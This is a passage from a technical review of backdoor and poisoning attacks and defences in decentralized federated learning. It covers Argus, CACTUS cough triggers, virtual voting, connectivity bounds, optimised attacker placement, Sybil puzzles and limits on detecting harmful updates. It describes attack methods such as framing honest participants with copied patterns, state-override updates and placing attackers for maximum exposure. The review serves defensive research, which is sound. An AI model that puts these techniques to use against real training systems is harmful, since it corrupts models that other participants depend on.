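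Argus therefore ejects a neighbour only after a run of rejections. Two consecutive rejections make the neighbour a suspect, and one more in the next three rounds leads to permanent ejection. For an honest neighbour, the chance that such a run starts in a particular round is $0.011^2$ for the first two rejections, times $1-0.989^3$, or about 3.3%, for at least one more in the following three rounds. There are 48 rounds in which the run could start and still lead to ejection by round 50, so the chance of wrongful ejection is at most

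$$48 \times 0.011^2 \times (1 - 0.989^3) \approx 0.0002$$

or 0.02%. Attackers rarely escape the same rule. Argus accepted 20% of their updates, and at that rate an attacker's chance of avoiding ejection for 50 rounds is below 0.01%.

The bound of 0.02% is too low because false alarms tend to cluster. If a neighbour's data look odd in one round, they probably still look odd in the next. Biswas and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.09 between consecutive rounds, which is small but raises the bound to 0.62%. A correlation of 0.3 would raise it to 5.2%.

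These bounds also cover only one honest participant judging one honest neighbour for 50 rounds. Training on CIFAR-10 lasted 160 rounds, and if the two attackers were not linked to each other, the network contained 36 such pairings. With the measured correlation, the same formula then allows an average of up to 0.7 wrongful ejections per training run. The formula also assumes that every honest participant has the same false-alarm rate, but participants with unusual data may trigger most of the false alarms.

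False alarms were far more common on FEMNIST, where Argus rejected between 27% and 40% of honest updates across eight triggers. Random patterns look more alike on these images, which makes accidental matches more likely. The rate for CIFAR-10 includes updates from neighbours that were already suspects or ejected, so part of the FEMNIST rate may come from honest neighbours whom participants had permanently excluded. If the alarms were instead independent, a rate of 27% would get more than nine in ten honest neighbours ejected within the 80 rounds of training. Either way, wrongful ejections were probably common. Accuracy still stayed within about one point of the ideal defence, but wrongful ejections could do much more harm on a task where participants depend more on each other's data.

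Argus can also eject an honest participant whose model an attacker has infected. Biswas and colleagues intended this because such a participant would keep spreading the backdoor for many rounds. The ejection is permanent, though, even if the participant's model later recovers.

### Missing and lying witnesses

Participants need to know who their neighbours' other neighbours are. Biswas and colleagues also assume that everyone has at least $\kappa+1$ honest neighbours. When $\kappa$ is 1, this guarantees that each honest neighbour of an attacker has at least one honest witness to ask.

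Without such a witness, a participant loses most of its protection. In one test, the backdoor worked 15.8% of the time on the model of an attacker's only honest neighbour, compared with an average of 5.4% across all honest participants. The worst case was a ring of 16 participants with two attackers next to each other. The honest participants on either side of them had no honest witness, and the backdoor worked on their models up to 48.5% of the time. The damage stayed local, with an average of 5.7% across the other honest participants.

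Witnesses can also lie. An attacker can shield another attacker by replying that it found nothing, or frame an honest participant by sending a pattern that supports a false alarm. The attackers in the experiments did both, but their framing was weak because they sent random patterns, which seldom match.

The protocol seems to allow a stronger attack that the experiments did not include. Suppose $i$ wrongly suspects an honest participant $j$, and another of $j$'s neighbours is malicious. The malicious neighbour can ask $i$ about $j$, receive $i$'s pattern, and send it back as its own finding. When $\kappa$ is 1, this one lie is enough to have $j$'s update rejected. The attacker would have many opportunities under strong heterogeneity, because the local search then flags many honest updates. Participants could prevent this attack by exchanging hashes of their patterns (short fingerprints that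 fix the content without revealing it) before exchanging the patterns themselves.

Raising $\kappa$ makes framing harder but shielding easier. When each participant has three neighbours, only two witnesses can report on $j$. If $\kappa$ is 1, one successful liar can frame an honest participant, and if $\kappa$ is 2, one liar can shield an attacker. Additional neighbours help only if enough of them are honest. In a test with eight participants, all linked to each other, half were attackers and $\kappa$ was 3. An honest participant who suspected an attacker therefore needed matching patterns from all three other honest participants. Argus caught only 16.4% of the malicious updates, and the backdoor succeeded 26% of the time.

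An attacker could also try to make honest witnesses disagree by sending each neighbour a model with a different trigger. Biswas and colleagues suggest that neighbours attach a hash of the model they received to every question and answer, which would expose the difference. Moving the trigger between rounds is harder to prevent, but it weakens the attack. When the attackers placed the trigger, a square, at random within a quarter of the image in each round, the backdoor's success rate fell from 79.0% to 49.7% without a defence, and was 1.7% with Argus.

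### Triggers that are not patches

The comparison works only if the trigger has a shape that two observers can reconstruct. Argus looks for a small pattern added at a particular place in an image, but a semantic trigger is a natural feature of the input, such as a pair of sunglasses, whose position and size vary between photographs. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that Argus does not cover semantic triggers. In May 2026 they described it as an open question whether these attacks work in decentralized learning at all.

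In September, Feng and Stiller (2026) showed in *CACTUS* that they can. One of their attacks uses a cough to make a speech recogniser hear the word "stop". The attackers mix coughs into recordings of "stop" without changing any labels. They measure how the cough changes the model's internal representation of each recording and average these changes. They then add the average change to the representations of other words and train the model to answer "stop". Averaging gives the attackers a consistent signal even though the cough comes at a different moment in each recording.

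The main test had ten participants, three of them attackers, all linked to each other and holding similar data. Feng and Stiller tried nine rules for combining updates. On average the cough worked 51.2% of the time, but the rate was above 85% under five of the rules, including plain averaging and the trimmed mean, and below 2% under the other four, including Krum and MultiKrum. Accuracy on recordings without a cough fell by only 0.09 points.

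Krum's success did not carry over to all tasks. On titles of Reddit posts about the war in Ukraine, where the trigger was a phrase about sources or evidence, the backdoor worked 78.6% of the time under Krum. Two older attacks did slightly better than this one on the titles when averaged over all nine rules. On photographs of faces, sunglasses changed the predicted hair colour to the attackers' choice only 20.3% of the time on average.

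The attack also needs favourable conditions. With one attacker among the ten participants, the cough worked 1.1% of the time. With 30% of participants malicious, the average success rate fell to 15.2% in a ring, 11.3% with very heterogeneous data, and 6.0% in a network of 50. The main Argus tests had two attackers among 16 participants (12.5%), and each participant had only three neighbours, so CACTUS might have achieved little there even without a defence.

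*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) found that semantic triggers had high success rates in federated learning, including against MultiKrum, and warns that testing only with artificial patches can make a defence look stronger than it is. In Feng and Stiller's decentralized tests, the same attack had average success rates of only 0.4% on speech and 4.9% on faces, so results from one setting are a poor guide to the other.

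Feng and Stiller did not test Argus. Its present search would have little chance of reconstructing a trigger such as a pair of sunglasses, and its similarity measure could not compare triggers that are sounds, such as coughs. Neighbours might still be able to compare the direction in which the trigger shifts the model's internal representation, because CACTUS depends on that direction being consistent. They would first need a way to find it without knowing the trigger.

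### Voting on where updates came from

Neighbours can compare their findings only if they are looking at the same model. In *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*, Taherpour and Wang (2026) designed a system, gspDAG-FL, in which the network first agrees on which models exist and who made them. Each participant signs its new model, which then passes from neighbour to neighbour in a series of short steps. Every recipient signs a receipt. Some participants, 40% in the experiments, also act as record keepers. They collect the receipts, but not the models, and use them to work out who had received which models at each step.

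From this record, each record keeper calculates how every participant would vote on a model, based on what had reached that participant by then. The participants don't send any votes, which is why the procedure is called virtual voting. The record keepers then exchange their results and certify a model if more than two thirds of them confirm it. If a participant has signed two different models for the same round, the record keepers exclude both models. This blocks the attack described earlier in which a malicious participant sends each neighbour a slightly different model. The guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the record keepers are malicious.

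A certificate shows where a model came from, but not whether it is safe, so each participant still judges the models by itself. It rejects a model that is unusually far from its own previous model or that moved in an unusual direction. After the vote, it also discards models whose outputs on its test data differ too much from those of its previous model. The test data contain no triggers, so backdoored models can still pass. Unlike the participants in Argus, these participants never compare the evidence for their suspicions.

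The system also deals with free-riders who resend an old model, whom Taherpour and Wang call lazy. A participant rejects any model that is almost identical to its own from the previous round. In the main tests, two of 15 participants were malicious and one was lazy. The system caught 96.1% of their bad updates on handwritten digits and 95.7% on a language task, with false-alarm rates of 0.35% and 0.34%. At these rates, an honest participant would have about a 16% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent rounds, but the system would reject only the flagged update, without ejecting the participant.

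Taherpour and Wang do not report a separate detection rate for the lazy participant, but their counts imply that the system caught at least 88 of that participant's 100 replays. In 100 rounds on the digits, the three bad participants sent 300 bad updates, and the system missed 12, even if all of those came from the lazy participant. The replays were undisguised, however, and the added noise described earlier would defeat the test for old models.

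The agreement requires more messages than Argus does. A participant sends at most one model per step, and a round typically took 11 or 12 steps. D-PSGD would send eight models per participant, one to each neighbour in these tests. Each participant also reports to all the record keepers at every step, for a total of 90 small messages per step with 15 participants and 4,000 with 100. On the digits, the delay per round roughly tripled as the network grew from 5 to 100 participants, while it grew about sevenfold and ninefold in two blockchain systems.

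### Signed reports about who is linked to whom

A malicious participant can also interfere with a comparison by lying about the network. If $j$ names only its accomplices as neighbours, $i$ will ask only them about $j$'s update, and they will all reply that they found nothing suspicious. The signed reports in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* could protect against this. One check on these reports needs no outside information, because $j$'s list of neighbours must contain $i$ if the two have exchanged messages in the current round.

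Each participant keeps a trust score for every other, which is roughly the share of its reports that later evidence has confirmed. Recent evidence counts for more, and the score is lower while there is little evidence. When reports conflict, the receiver adds up the trust scores on each side. If two participants with scores of 0.9 report a link and one with a score of 0.1 denies it, confidence in the link is 1.8/1.9, or about 95%. Reports that have travelled further count for less. The receiver can also require several independent witnesses, so that a single trusted participant cannot invent a link.

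The experiments simulated 100 moving participants who trained models to recognise physical activities from phone and wearable sensors. The malicious participants left all honest ones off their lists and sent very noisy models. When 30% were malicious, honest participants' trust in each other rose to about 0.986 on the phone data, while their trust in malicious participants fell to 0.012. No malicious model received any weight in the averages, even when 80% of participants were malicious.

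These lies were easy to catch, because every list contradicted something its recipient knew first-hand. A liar who names everyone it is in contact with, but invents or hides other links, would pass this check and could be caught only through other participants' reports. The noisy models were easy to catch as well. Participants also rejected any model that was more than five times as large as their own or performed badly on their data, so the zero weight does not show how much the signed reports contributed.

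The reports are small. In these experiments a participant had about 50 others within range, so a list of their numbers takes a few hundred bytes, compared with about 700 kilobytes for the model used on the phone data. Participants can forward reports, but the protocol limits how far each report travels and how many a participant forwards from the same source. Testing other participants' models takes more work, so each participant works with at most five partners at a time.

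Participants who excluded every malicious model did not always do better than they would have by training alone. On the phone data, they did better when 10% to 30% of the network was malicious. When 40% to 80% was malicious, their accuracy was 86% to 91%, compared with about 92% for participants who trained alone. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the method beats training alone at every share tested. On the other dataset, which has twice as many activities to tell apart, collaboration was better at every share.

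## How many malicious participants can a network tolerate?

In federated learning, people usually describe the danger by the share of participants who are malicious. He and colleagues prove that this share is a poor guide in decentralized networks, using an example with only one attacker.

In one example network, a single link joins two groups of 100 honest participants, and everyone is linked to everyone else in their own group. An attacker has one link to each group, so it makes up 0.5% of the participants and holds 2 of the 9,903 links. Each participant holds the number 0 or 1, and the honest participants want to find their average. Everyone in group A holds 0. In the first case, everyone in group B also holds 0, while the attacker imitates a whole group whose members hold 1, so the correct average is 0. In the second case, everyone in group B holds 1 and the attacker imitates a group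 whose members hold 0, so the correct average is 0.5. Group A receives the same messages in both cases, so any method must give it the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

The attacker succeeds because the honest groups have only one link to each other. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends on how much weight its honest neighbours give it and how well the honest participants would be connected without it. If removing the attackers splits the honest participants into separate groups, those groups have no reliable way to exchange information. Many attackers may do little harm if honest participants give them little weight. The attackers' share of all participants is a good measure of the harm they can do only when everyone is linked to everyone else with equal weights.

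### Two measures of connection

The algebraic connectivity, $\mu_2$, measures how hard it is for a network to stay divided. Give each honest participant a number so that the numbers average zero. Square the difference across every link, add up the squares, and divide by the sum of the squared numbers themselves. The algebraic connectivity is the smallest result that any choice of numbers can produce:

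$$\mu_2 = \min_{\sum_i x_i = 0} \frac{\sum_{\text{links } ij} (x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

If $\mu_2$ is small, distant participants can disagree widely while every linked pair almost agrees, and averaging between neighbours then corrects the disagreement slowly.

In a ring of six participants, the numbers 2, 1, −1, −2, −1 and 1 give the smallest result. The squared differences and the squared numbers both add up to 12, so $\mu_2 = 1$. In a complete graph, where all six are linked to each other, the same numbers give 72/12 = 6, as does every other choice, so $\mu_2 = 6$. Larger rings are much worse, with $\mu_2$ at 0.27 for 12 participants and 0.011 for 60.

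The spectral gap, $\gamma$, depends on the mixing weights and measures how fast averaging removes disagreement. After one round, the distance between the participants' values and their overall average is at most $1-\gamma$ times what it was. If each participant in the ring of six gives itself and its two neighbours a weight of 1/3, one round turns the numbers above into 4/3, 2/3, −2/3, −4/3, −2/3 and 2/3. This removes a third of the disagreement, so $\gamma = 1/3$. In the complete graph with weights of 1/6, everyone reaches the average in one round, so $\gamma = 1$.

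### What ClippedGossip guarantees

He and colleagues combine these ideas in a guarantee for ClippedGossip, which limits how far each neighbour's model can pull a participant's own. Let $\delta_{\max}$ be the largest total mixing weight that any honest participant gives to malicious neighbours. If $\delta_{\max}$ is at most of order $\gamma^2$, training brings the average squared gradient down to a level of order

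$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}$$

The gradient is taken of the honest participants' joint objective, at the average of their models. It would be zero if training had reached a point where no small change to that average model improved the objective. The formula gives the error that may remain no matter how long training lasts.

The first factor, $\delta_{\max}$, is the attackers' influence, and without attackers the remaining error is zero. The second, $\zeta^2$, is the heterogeneity of the honest participants' data. If their data are similar, honest training keeps moving every model towards the same solution, and the attackers can slow training but not permanently shift its result. The last factor, $1/\gamma^2$, makes the possible error larger in poorly connected networks, where the spectral gap $\gamma$ is small, and halving the gap quadruples the possible error.

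Suppose one attacker joins each of the example networks and links to all six honest participants, who use equal weights. One participant in seven is then malicious in both networks. In the ring, each honest participant gives the attacker a weight of 1/4, and the spectral gap of the honest participants is also 1/4, so $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$ is 4. In the complete graph, the attacker's weight is 1/7 and the gap is 6/7, so the ratio is 0.19. The possible error is about 21 times larger in the ring, where the attacker's weight may also be too large for the guarantee to apply.

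He and colleagues tested the ratio on the simpler task of averaging numbers under attack. The final error grew almost in proportion to $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$, and neither factor alone predicted it. They recommend adding random links between honest participants. In their network of two groups, one extra link raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, reducing $1/\gamma^2$ by a factor of 3.4.

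Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that the guarantee requires a clipping radius that participants can calculate only if they know which neighbours are honest. The radius they can compute in practice has no such proof, but it has worked in networks for which the theory guarantees little. The two networks in which ClippedGossip did best under four attacks had spectral gaps of only 0.084 and 0.131.

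### The limit for any method

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, looked for the point at which every method fails. They require very little of a method: after the participants exchange models, the honest ones must be closer, on average, to the honest starting average than they were before. Let $b$ be the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest participant has (or their total weight, if links have different weights). Knowing only $b$ and the algebraic connectivity of the honest participants, nobody can guarantee even this small improvement unless

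$$2b < \mu_2$$

The proof divides the participants into three groups of equal size. Each participant is linked to everyone in their own group and to $k$ members of each of the other two groups. One group is malicious, but the honest participants don't know which.

Suppose the first group holds the value $x$, the second holds $y$, and the third is malicious. The attackers tell the first group that they hold $x$. The first group cannot rule out that the second group is the malicious one, in which case all the honest participants would already agree on $x$ and any change would make things worse. The first group therefore has to keep $x$. The attackers tell the second group that they hold $y$, so it keeps $y$ for the same reason, and the two honest groups never move closer together.

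In this network $b = k$ and $\mu_2 = 2k$, which is exactly where the condition stops holding. The groups can be any size. With 100 participants in each group and $k = 1$, every honest participant has 100 honest neighbours and one malicious neighbour, and all methods still fail. A large honest majority in every neighbourhood is therefore not enough if honest groups have few links to each other.

Gaucher and colleagues also designed a practical rule, CS+, which sets the clipping radius at the $2b$-th largest distance among the neighbours. Its guarantee holds when $4b < \mu_2$, so it tolerates about half as many attackers as the limit allows. They show that clipping could reach the limit if participants knew who was honest, but it is an open question whether any practical rule can. The table shows how many malicious neighbours each honest participant can have before each method's guarantee fails,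 for CS+ and two earlier methods: nearest neighbour averaging, which discards the $b$ most distant models, and iterative outlier scissors. The number of honest participants is $h$.

| Method | Condition | Ring, 6 honest | Complete graph, 6 honest | Complete graph, 30 honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any method | $2b < \mu_2$ | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| CS+ | $4b < \mu_2$ | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Nearest neighbour averaging | $8b < \mu_2$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
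| Iterative outlier scissors | $8b\sqrt{h} \le \mu_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a complete graph, the limit allows fewer than a third of participants to be malicious, which agrees with the classical result for unreliable computer networks. For CS+, the limit is fewer than a fifth. In a ring of four or more honest participants, the condition does not allow each of them to have even one malicious neighbour.

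Some methods may still work on the ring despite its zeros. Gaucher and colleagues stress that their limit is a worst case over all networks with the same $b$ and $\mu_2$, so a guarantee based on other features of a network might allow more attackers. One older measure, $r$-robustness, appears in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026). A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of participants, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. The ring of six is 1-robust and the complete graph is 3-robust. The measure suits methods that discard suspicious neighbours, because if everyone ignores up to $k$ neighbours, the remaining network is still $(r-k)$-robust. In the ring, robustness can fall to zero if each participant ignores one neighbour. He and colleagues object that measures of this type cannot easily account for mixing weights.

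Silent attackers reduce the limits further. If everyone waits for all their neighbours, a malicious participant can stop training by sending nothing. Participants can instead continue training once the total weight of the missing neighbours is at most $b$, but the bound for CS+ then requires $8b < \mu_2$, which halves the number of attackers it covers.

Gaucher and colleagues also use the theory to design a stronger attack, in which the attackers find the pattern of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly and push each honest participant further along it. In the ring of six, that pattern is 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, so the attackers would push opposite sides of the ring apart. In a test with two linked groups of 13 honest participants learning to recognise handwritten digits, this attack disrupted ClippedGossip, nearest neighbour averaging and iterative outlier scissors more than two older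 attacks did, while CS+ resisted it well. These results come from a single run.

### Where the attackers sit

These conditions depend on the worst-placed honest participant, so attackers gain by choosing their positions. Experiments often place attackers at random. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* tests earlier methods on random networks and notes that it could assume a limit on the number of malicious neighbours only because the attackers were placed at random. Its own method does not use a fixed network and does not need this assumption, even if attackers change identities between rounds.

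Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, searched for the most damaging positions. They score a set of attackers $B$ by the average exposure of the honest participants $H$ over $T$ rounds:

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}$$

The term $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight with which participant $k$'s model reaches participant $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. The score depends only on the network and the mixing weights, so an attacker can calculate it before training begins. In a ring of 12 participants, two adjacent attackers have two honest neighbours in total, while two on opposite sides have four, so separating them doubles the exposure in the first round. The search adds attackers one at a time, choosing the position that raises the score most, and then swaps positions until no swap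 raises the score further.

In Gabrielli and Tolomei's main tests, 50 participants, five of them malicious, trained models for 30 rounds to recognise handwritten digits, using plain averaging and similar data. The tests covered six kinds of network with roughly four to five links per participant. The table shows how often a backdoor worked on the honest participants' models, in per cent.

| Network | Random positions | Most links | Optimised positions |
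|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tightly linked groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Groups with more links between them (dragonfly) | 41.4 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| A few hubs with many links (scale-free) | 19.7 | 49.6 | 59.5 |
| Loose communities | 27.2 | 56.0 | 64.7 |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 17.0 | 50.4 | 60.6 |
| Links only between nearby participants | 32.3 | 29.3 | 48.9 |

The attackers' positions mattered most in networks where some participants have many more links than others. Taking over the best-connected participants was already quite effective there, but it worked no better than choosing participants at random in the two networks made of tight groups. An untargeted attack showed the same tendency with smaller differences, lowering honest participants' accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points from random positions and by about 21 from optimised ones.

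The attackers kept their advantage when Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated the backdoor attack against BALANCE, the distance test with a shrinking radius, using 20 participants and four attackers. Moving the attackers from their positions in BALANCE's original evaluation to optimised ones raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% in a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring, with the number of attackers, the attack and the network unchanged. A good test result may therefore depend more on the attackers' positions than on the defence.

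The attacker in these tests knows the whole network, which never changes. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) tried a weaker attacker that could see only 20% of a 60-participant network. It controlled three participants, who poisoned half of their training data and multiplied their updates by ten. After training, the backdoor worked 98% of the time, compared with 99% for an attacker who knew the whole network.

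Central positions mainly made the attack work sooner. While the models' accuracy on clean data was between 90% and 93%, attackers chosen for their central positions were generally about twice as successful as randomly chosen ones. When accuracy reached 97%, the attack was highly successful from any position. Keeping attackers out of central positions would therefore most help participants who stop training early.

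Syros and colleagues also found that networks with hubs were the most vulnerable of the three kinds they compared. Hubs may not be the only reason, because participants in that network also had more links, averaging 19 compared with 12 and 5.5 in the others. Their defence clips neighbours' updates ten times more tightly than a participant's own. When 10% of participants were malicious, it reduced the backdoor's success to zero, and clean accuracy reached 96%.

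Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, isolated the effect of hubs more clearly by comparing randomly chosen attackers with the best-connected ones in networks of 150 participants, 30% of them malicious. In a network where the number of links per participant varied widely, using the best-connected participants as attackers raised the backdoor's success by 48 percentage points on average and lowered clean accuracy by 38. In a small-world network, where most participants have a similar number of links, the differences were 1 and 6 points. The large drop in clean accuracy is a drawback for attackers, who want to go unnoticed.

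In another test on the uneven network, each participant was online only 20% of the time. Twenty well-connected attackers did almost as much harm as 40 random ones.

The best positions for attackers also depend on the defence. Spreading out increases their exposure under plain averaging, but against Argus, which needs honest witnesses, two attackers in a ring did the most damage to their neighbours when they were adjacent. Testing a network only against well-spread attackers could miss that weakness.

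### False identities

An attacker in an open network may be able to join many times under different names, without taking over anyone else's computer. This is called a Sybil attack. Suppose a participant has three honest neighbours and gives everyone, including itself, equal weight. An attacker who joins as one new neighbour gets 20% of the weight, but one who joins as 12 gets 75%. All the limits above are on the number of malicious identities, so they offer no protection if an attacker can create as many as it likes.

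*Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, by Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, proposes SyDeLP, a protocol in which a participant must solve a computational puzzle before its update counts. Each additional identity therefore requires more computation. The puzzle takes a fixed number of sequential steps, so extra processors do not speed it up, but others can check the answer quickly. Because the puzzle is tied to the participant's identity and the latest entry in a shared ledger, an attacker cannot reuse an answer for another identity or prepare it in advance.

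A group of verifiers checks the puzzles and uses a robust aggregation rule, MultiKrum in the experiments, to select updates. Each time the rule accepts a participant's update, the participant's score $\Phi$ rises by 1, and each time it rejects one, the score falls by 1, though never below 0. The next puzzle then has the difficulty

$$D_\Phi = D\left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi}$$

where $D$ is the starting difficulty, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\alpha \ge 1$ controls how fast puzzles become easier.

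An attacker can exploit this discount by sending honest updates until its puzzles become easier, then using the computing power it saves to add identities. If it can solve $P$ full puzzles per round, it starts with $P$ identities. Mosqueda González and colleagues chose the formula so that the attacker can add at most $(\alpha-1)P/(T-1)$ identities in each later round, which limits it to $\alpha P$ by the end. The system is safe if $\alpha P \le \beta$, where $\beta$ is the number of bad updates that the aggregation rule can tolerate.

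A larger discount for honest participants therefore means less protection. The experiments use 100 rounds and a tolerance of 40 bad updates. With these values and no discount ($\alpha = 1$), an honest participant solves 100 full puzzles, and the system withstands an attacker who can solve up to 40 per round. With $\alpha = 2$, a participant whose updates are always accepted does work equal to about 63 full puzzles, but the attacker must be limited to 20 per round. With $\alpha = 4$, the figures are about 31 and 10. Honest participants also need computers fast enough to finish the training and the puzzle before the deadline, which may exclude some of them.

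Participants with unusual data may never get the discount. With these settings, MultiKrum rejects 40 of 100 updates in every round, however good they are. The experiments had 33 malicious participants, so MultiKrum rejected at least seven honest updates each round. If the same seven participants are always the outliers, they keep paying full price and contribute nothing to the model.

In the experiments, participants learned to recognise spam text messages. The results provide little evidence about the puzzles, because Mosqueda González and colleagues fixed the number of malicious participants, did not build the ledger, and left the patient attacker for future work. The results mainly show how well MultiKrum filtered the updates. In most cases, it kept performance close to the level without an attack, but the F1 score fell almost to zero when the false identities trained separate models on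 reversed labels.

SyDeLP also limits the number of false identities across the whole system, which is enough when verifiers combine all the updates in one place. But in a network where participants average only with their neighbours, an attacker could gather all its identities around one target. By solving three puzzles per round, it could surround a participant that accepts only three neighbours.

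## Can a participant recognise harmful updates without already knowing the task?

Participants usually join a network because their own data are too few or too narrow to train a good model, but they have to judge their neighbours' updates with that same data. Raynal and Troncoso argue that this puts robustness in conflict with learning, because a participant who can reliably reject harmful updates has little to gain from other people's updates.

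An ideal test would measure the largest error an update could cause on any input. Nobody can compute that, because it would require knowing the right answer to every input the model might receive, so every real test measures a substitute, usually a distance or the model's performance on a sample. Raynal and Troncoso make a separate argument for each.

### Two games

They first define the two goals as games. In the first, a referee obtains one benign and one malicious update and shows the participant one of them. Using its own data and anything else it can see under the protocol, the participant must say whether the update is benign or malicious. A participant who guesses at random is right half the time. The game doesn't fix how the attacker makes the malicious update, so it covers attackers who adapt to the test.

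In the second game, the participant must produce a good model $m$ from its local data alone. It wins if the model's average loss on the whole task, $L_D$, is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$L_D(m) - \min_{m'} L_D(m') < \varepsilon$$

Learning potential is how much better the participant would do in this second game if it also had the other participants' data. In their experiments, Raynal and Troncoso measure it as a difference in accuracy. If a participant would reach 70% accuracy by training alone and 95% with everyone's data, its learning potential is 25 percentage points.

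### Distance tests: room to learn is room to manipulate

A distance test accepts any update within a radius $\tau$ of some reference. If any harmful update lies within that radius, an attacker can send it and pass the test. A radius small enough to exclude every harmful update would also exclude most of the useful information that honest neighbours send.

Small steps in the same direction also add up, as with the constant bias described earlier. At best, an attacker needs about $d/\tau$ rounds to move a model by a distance $d$. If the target is 50 units away, that is 50 rounds with a radius $\tau$ of 1 and ten with a radius of 5. Under clipping, an attacker with a mixing weight of 1/4 needs four times as many rounds, and honest training may undo part of each step.

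Raynal and Troncoso apply the same reasoning to repaired rules. Ozfatura and colleagues broke a clipping rule and proposed moving its reference point at random to repair it. Raynal and Troncoso reply that if honest participants can still learn under the repaired rule, some attacker can still manipulate them.

The experiments tested three distance rules on MNIST digits over 50 rounds, with 20 participants, two of them attackers. ClippedGossip ran with every participant linked to every other, while MultiKrum and RoFL ran on a server. In RoFL, participants prove cryptographically that the length of their updates does not exceed a set limit.

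The attackers used a method called state override. Suppose three honest participants hold 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter, and the attacker wants the average to be 0. It adds up the honest values and sends −3.0. Clipping limits how far each received value can pull a participant from its own, but the attacker can still cancel what the honest neighbours contribute. If the participant holding 0.9 sets the limit at 0.3, its two honest neighbours pull it up by 0.1 and 0.2 before averaging. An attacker who sends 0.6 pulls it down by 0.3, which is within the limit, so the participant stays at 0.9 as if it had no neighbours.

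The attackers' target was a model with all parameters set to zero, which gives the same output for every input. When participants held heterogeneous data, honest participants' accuracy did not improve under any of the three rules, and with MultiKrum their models ended up close to the target. When participants held similar data, accuracy rose, but the models still moved towards the target. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that the attack would eventually have succeeded there too, though this conclusion extrapolates beyond the 50 rounds they ran.

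Varying the clipping radius shows the trade-off most clearly. With a radius of 0.5, the attackers made slow progress, but honest participants learned nothing in 50 rounds even when nobody attacked. With a radius of 5, honest participants learned quickly, but under attack their models almost reached the attackers' target before training ended. With a radius of 1, honest participants learned partially and were partially manipulated.

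Letting each participant recalculate its radius every round created another weakness. In the version tested, the radius depended on the distances to all neighbours, so attackers could enlarge it by driving the models apart. A simple attack of this kind almost tripled both the average radius and the speed at which the attackers could move a model.

### A good error rate and a useless model

Raynal and Troncoso also attacked a published medical system that predicts diabetes. Ten participants, two of them malicious, each held 39 to 80 patient records, and their data were similar. Under attack, the error rate settled at 32% with all three rules. The researchers who built the system had reported the same figure as their best result, so anyone watching the error rate would have concluded that the defences worked.

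The honest participants' models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. They were wrong 32% of the time only because about 32% of the patients in the test data had the disease. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the attack's success rate and the differences between participants alongside overall accuracy. Here, even a count of the errors for each diagnosis would have shown that the models missed every patient with diabetes.

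A third test used a system in which eleven cars learn to predict the steering angle from a photograph of the road. The attacked models made larger errors than the original researchers had reported. But Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 epochs instead of the original 3,000, which may account for some of the difference.

### Behaviour tests: those who judge well have least to learn

Suppose a participant's examples represent the whole task so well that, for every possible model, the average loss on the examples, $L_S$, is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true loss, $L_D$. The participant can then estimate the difference in true loss between any two models to within $\varepsilon$, so it can judge updates well by testing their behaviour.

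The same participant can also train a good model alone. Let $m_S$ be the model with the lowest loss on its examples and $m^*$ the best model for the whole task. Then

$$L_D(m_S) \le L_S(m_S) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le L_S(m^*) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le L_D(m^*) + \varepsilon$$

The first and last steps hold because the examples are representative, and the middle step holds because no model does better on the examples than $m_S$. The participant's own model is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so the participant has almost nothing to learn from others.

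If a participant would learn a lot from a neighbour's data, those data must cover some part of the task that its own data don't, and it cannot tell good updates from bad ones in that part. For example, a participant that has only seen the digits 0 and 1 can only learn the other eight from its neighbours, but it cannot check what they teach it about an 8.

Raynal and Troncoso tested this with ten participants on MNIST. Nine each held between 5% and 15% of the training data. They measured the judgement of the tenth, which held anything from a tiny fraction of the data to all of it. They tried two behaviour tests. RD-SVM evaluates the neighbour's model alone, and error-rate-based rejection evaluates the average with and without that model.

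This experiment had no attackers. Raynal and Troncoso called an update harmful if it failed the same test when they ran it on all of MNIST. With 10% of the data, a fair share among ten participants, the tenth participant accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9% under the other test. They call these accepted updates false positives because a positive verdict in their paper means "benign". Under the more usual convention, where a positive verdict means "harmful", they are false negatives.

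A participant that knew only two of the ten digits did worse, and half of the updates it accepted were harmful. As its data grew, its judgement improved and it had less left to learn, as the theory predicts. The improvement was sharp once it knew eight digits. Even with all the training data it made some mistakes, because the full dataset also contained images that nobody had trained on. A server that judged updates with its own test set faced the same trade-off.

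### How far the argument reaches

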